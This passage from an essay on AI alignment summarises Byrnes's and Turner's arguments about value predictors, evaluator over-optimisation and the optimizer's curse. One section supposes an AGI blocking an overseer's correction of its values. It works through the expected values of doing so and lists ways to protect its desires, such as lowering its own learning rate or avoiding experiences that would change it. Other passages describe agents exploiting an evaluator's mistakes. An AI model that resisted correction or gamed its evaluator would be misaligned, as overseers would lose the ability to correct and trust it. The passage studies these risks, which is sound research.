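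Byrnes thinks people overlook this problem because terms like "human flourishing" seem to apply so easily to new situations. People judge whether an unfamiliar future counts as flourishing by their own moral reactions, which an AGI wouldn't have. One commenter doubted this, since AI models such as Claude already reason well about fairly unfamiliar cases. The commenter also thought much of morality comes from culture and argument, because for most of history people with the usual social instincts lived alongside slavery without objecting. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this point wrongly. He still expects future AGIs to depend much less on imitating people, and so to lack the main thing that makes today's models behave well.

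A designer could also let some updates to the predictors through and block others, as a middle course between freezing them and keeping them perfectly accurate. Byrnes believes that human compassion works partly this way. In his view, the predictor that responds to the thought of an absent friend learns only when somebody is physically present, so people who harm an absent friend and get away with it don't steadily unlearn their compassion. An AGI rewarded only for its outward behaviour would learn from every undetected offence that it benefits from breaking rules. Byrnes doesn't claim to know which updates an AGI's designer should block. One reader added that the terms "under" and "over" misleadingly suggest a happy medium, since an AGI could easily have both problems at once.

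### When the agent protects or alters its heads

An AGI may also have a motive to control which updates occur. In the food-and-pain example, entering A is worth 0.36. Suppose an overseer is about to double the weight on pain, after which the agent would avoid A and get nothing. If the agent can prevent the change, and doing so subtracts 0.05 from this value, then by its present weights preventing the change is worth 0.31 and allowing it is worth 0.

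The heads can produce this result even if they have never been reweighted, because the agent's world-model predicts what the change would lead to and the heads evaluate that outcome. A reader of Byrnes's series made this point after wondering whether an AGI might know about reprogramming only in the detached way that Byrnes knows about cocaine. Byrnes agreed that an AGI with goals for the future would want control of the button that changes its desires, and said he had no good plan for this.

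The scorecard might not reveal that the agent plans to block the overseer. It would correctly show that the plan is attractive because of food, but it would show the same for an ordinary trip to A. Only a head that predicts interference with the overseer would distinguish the two plans.

Byrnes describes several ways an AGI could protect its desires. It could hack into its own code and lower the learning rate. It could influence which concepts get credit for a signal by choosing what to think about when the signal arrives. Or it could avoid experiences that would change it, which he calls deliberate incomplete exploration. Byrnes avoids cigarettes for the same reason, because he doesn't want to become addicted. This last method would be hard to spot from prediction errors, because a predictor makes no errors in situations the agent never enters.

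An agent might also want to change its own desires. For example, an AGI could value obeying the law but dislike having that value. Byrnes doesn't expect this conflict by default, because wanting to obey the law leads to obeying it, which the AGI already wants. But people often have such conflicts, which he thinks almost always involve pride or shame about how others see them.

An AGI may have little reason to inflate a head's output. If it considers rewriting its food head to always output 1,000, its present food head evaluates that plan, and the plan brings no food. The AGI would be tempted if it had come to value high outputs or reward for their own sake.

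Byrnes doesn't think it is realistic to make tampering impossible for a highly intelligent AGI that wants to do it. He hopes instead that the AGI will be too incompetent to interfere with its own learning early in training, and that by the time it is competent enough, it will want people to be able to correct it. He calls this transition terrifying, but he doesn't think resistance is inevitable, because people are often glad that their desires changed as they grew older. One reader objected that most people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them, and added that earlier researchers had tried and failed to design a lasting willingness to accept correction.

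### Whether to search against an evaluator at all

In 2022 Turner argued that designers should avoid this contest between search and evaluation. He imagined a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well, and compared a boy who comes to care about those things with one who cares about finding plans his mother would rate highly for them. The two boys act alike at first. Then the second boy notices that his mother has a crush on his gym teacher and overrates any plan that involves being near the teacher, so he works a little less and spends more time around the teacher. If he became superintelligent, he would look for whatever strange argument or string of symbols produced the highest rating. The first boy has no reason to look for one, because finding it would not count as working hard or behaving well.

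Turner concluded that an agent whose goal is a high evaluation will look for the evaluator's mistakes, and he doubted that anyone could build an evaluator without exploitable mistakes. He preferred an agent that wants diamonds to one that wants its plans to get high ratings for producing diamonds. The agent that wants diamonds could still compare a few plans and choose the one that seemed best, as long as a high rating wasn't its goal.

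Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, asked how anyone would give the agent the right values. If its trainers mistake a picture of diamonds for real ones and reward the agent, it may come to value pictures of diamonds and will then pursue them just as hard. Turner answered that values don't have to be perfect, and that an agent with values of its own wants to avoid being fooled about them. Shah replied that this covers only what the agent would regard as a mistake, and an agent that valued pictures of diamonds wouldn't regard pursuing them as one.

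The 2024 study that gave the formula for the gold score lends some support to Shah's side. It examined methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Over-optimisation still occurred with these methods when GPT-4's judgements were the measure of quality, and the same formula fitted well. Removing the explicit evaluator from training therefore doesn't remove the problem.

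Byrnes thought that Turner's real objection was to simple evaluators that never change and must judge an enormous range of plans. He also distinguished two kinds of agent. One acts on the thoughts that its critic rates highly, which he considered almost a tautology, like saying that people do what they feel motivated to do. The other thinks about its own critic and wants high ratings, as a hedonist wants to feel good. Turner did not disagree with this distinction. An agent with separate heads must be of the first kind but need not be of the second.

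The optimizer's curse affects even an agent that only wants diamonds, because it has to choose between plans using fallible predictions. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find an unusually good one, but also one that its predictors overrate. The agent could protect itself by considering fewer plans. If true values and errors have the same standard deviation σ, cutting the search from 1,000 plans to 10 lowers the average overestimate from 2.3σ to 1.1σ, but it lowers the average true value of the chosen plan by the same amount. Making the predictors more accurate reduces the overestimate without lowering the true value of the chosen plan.
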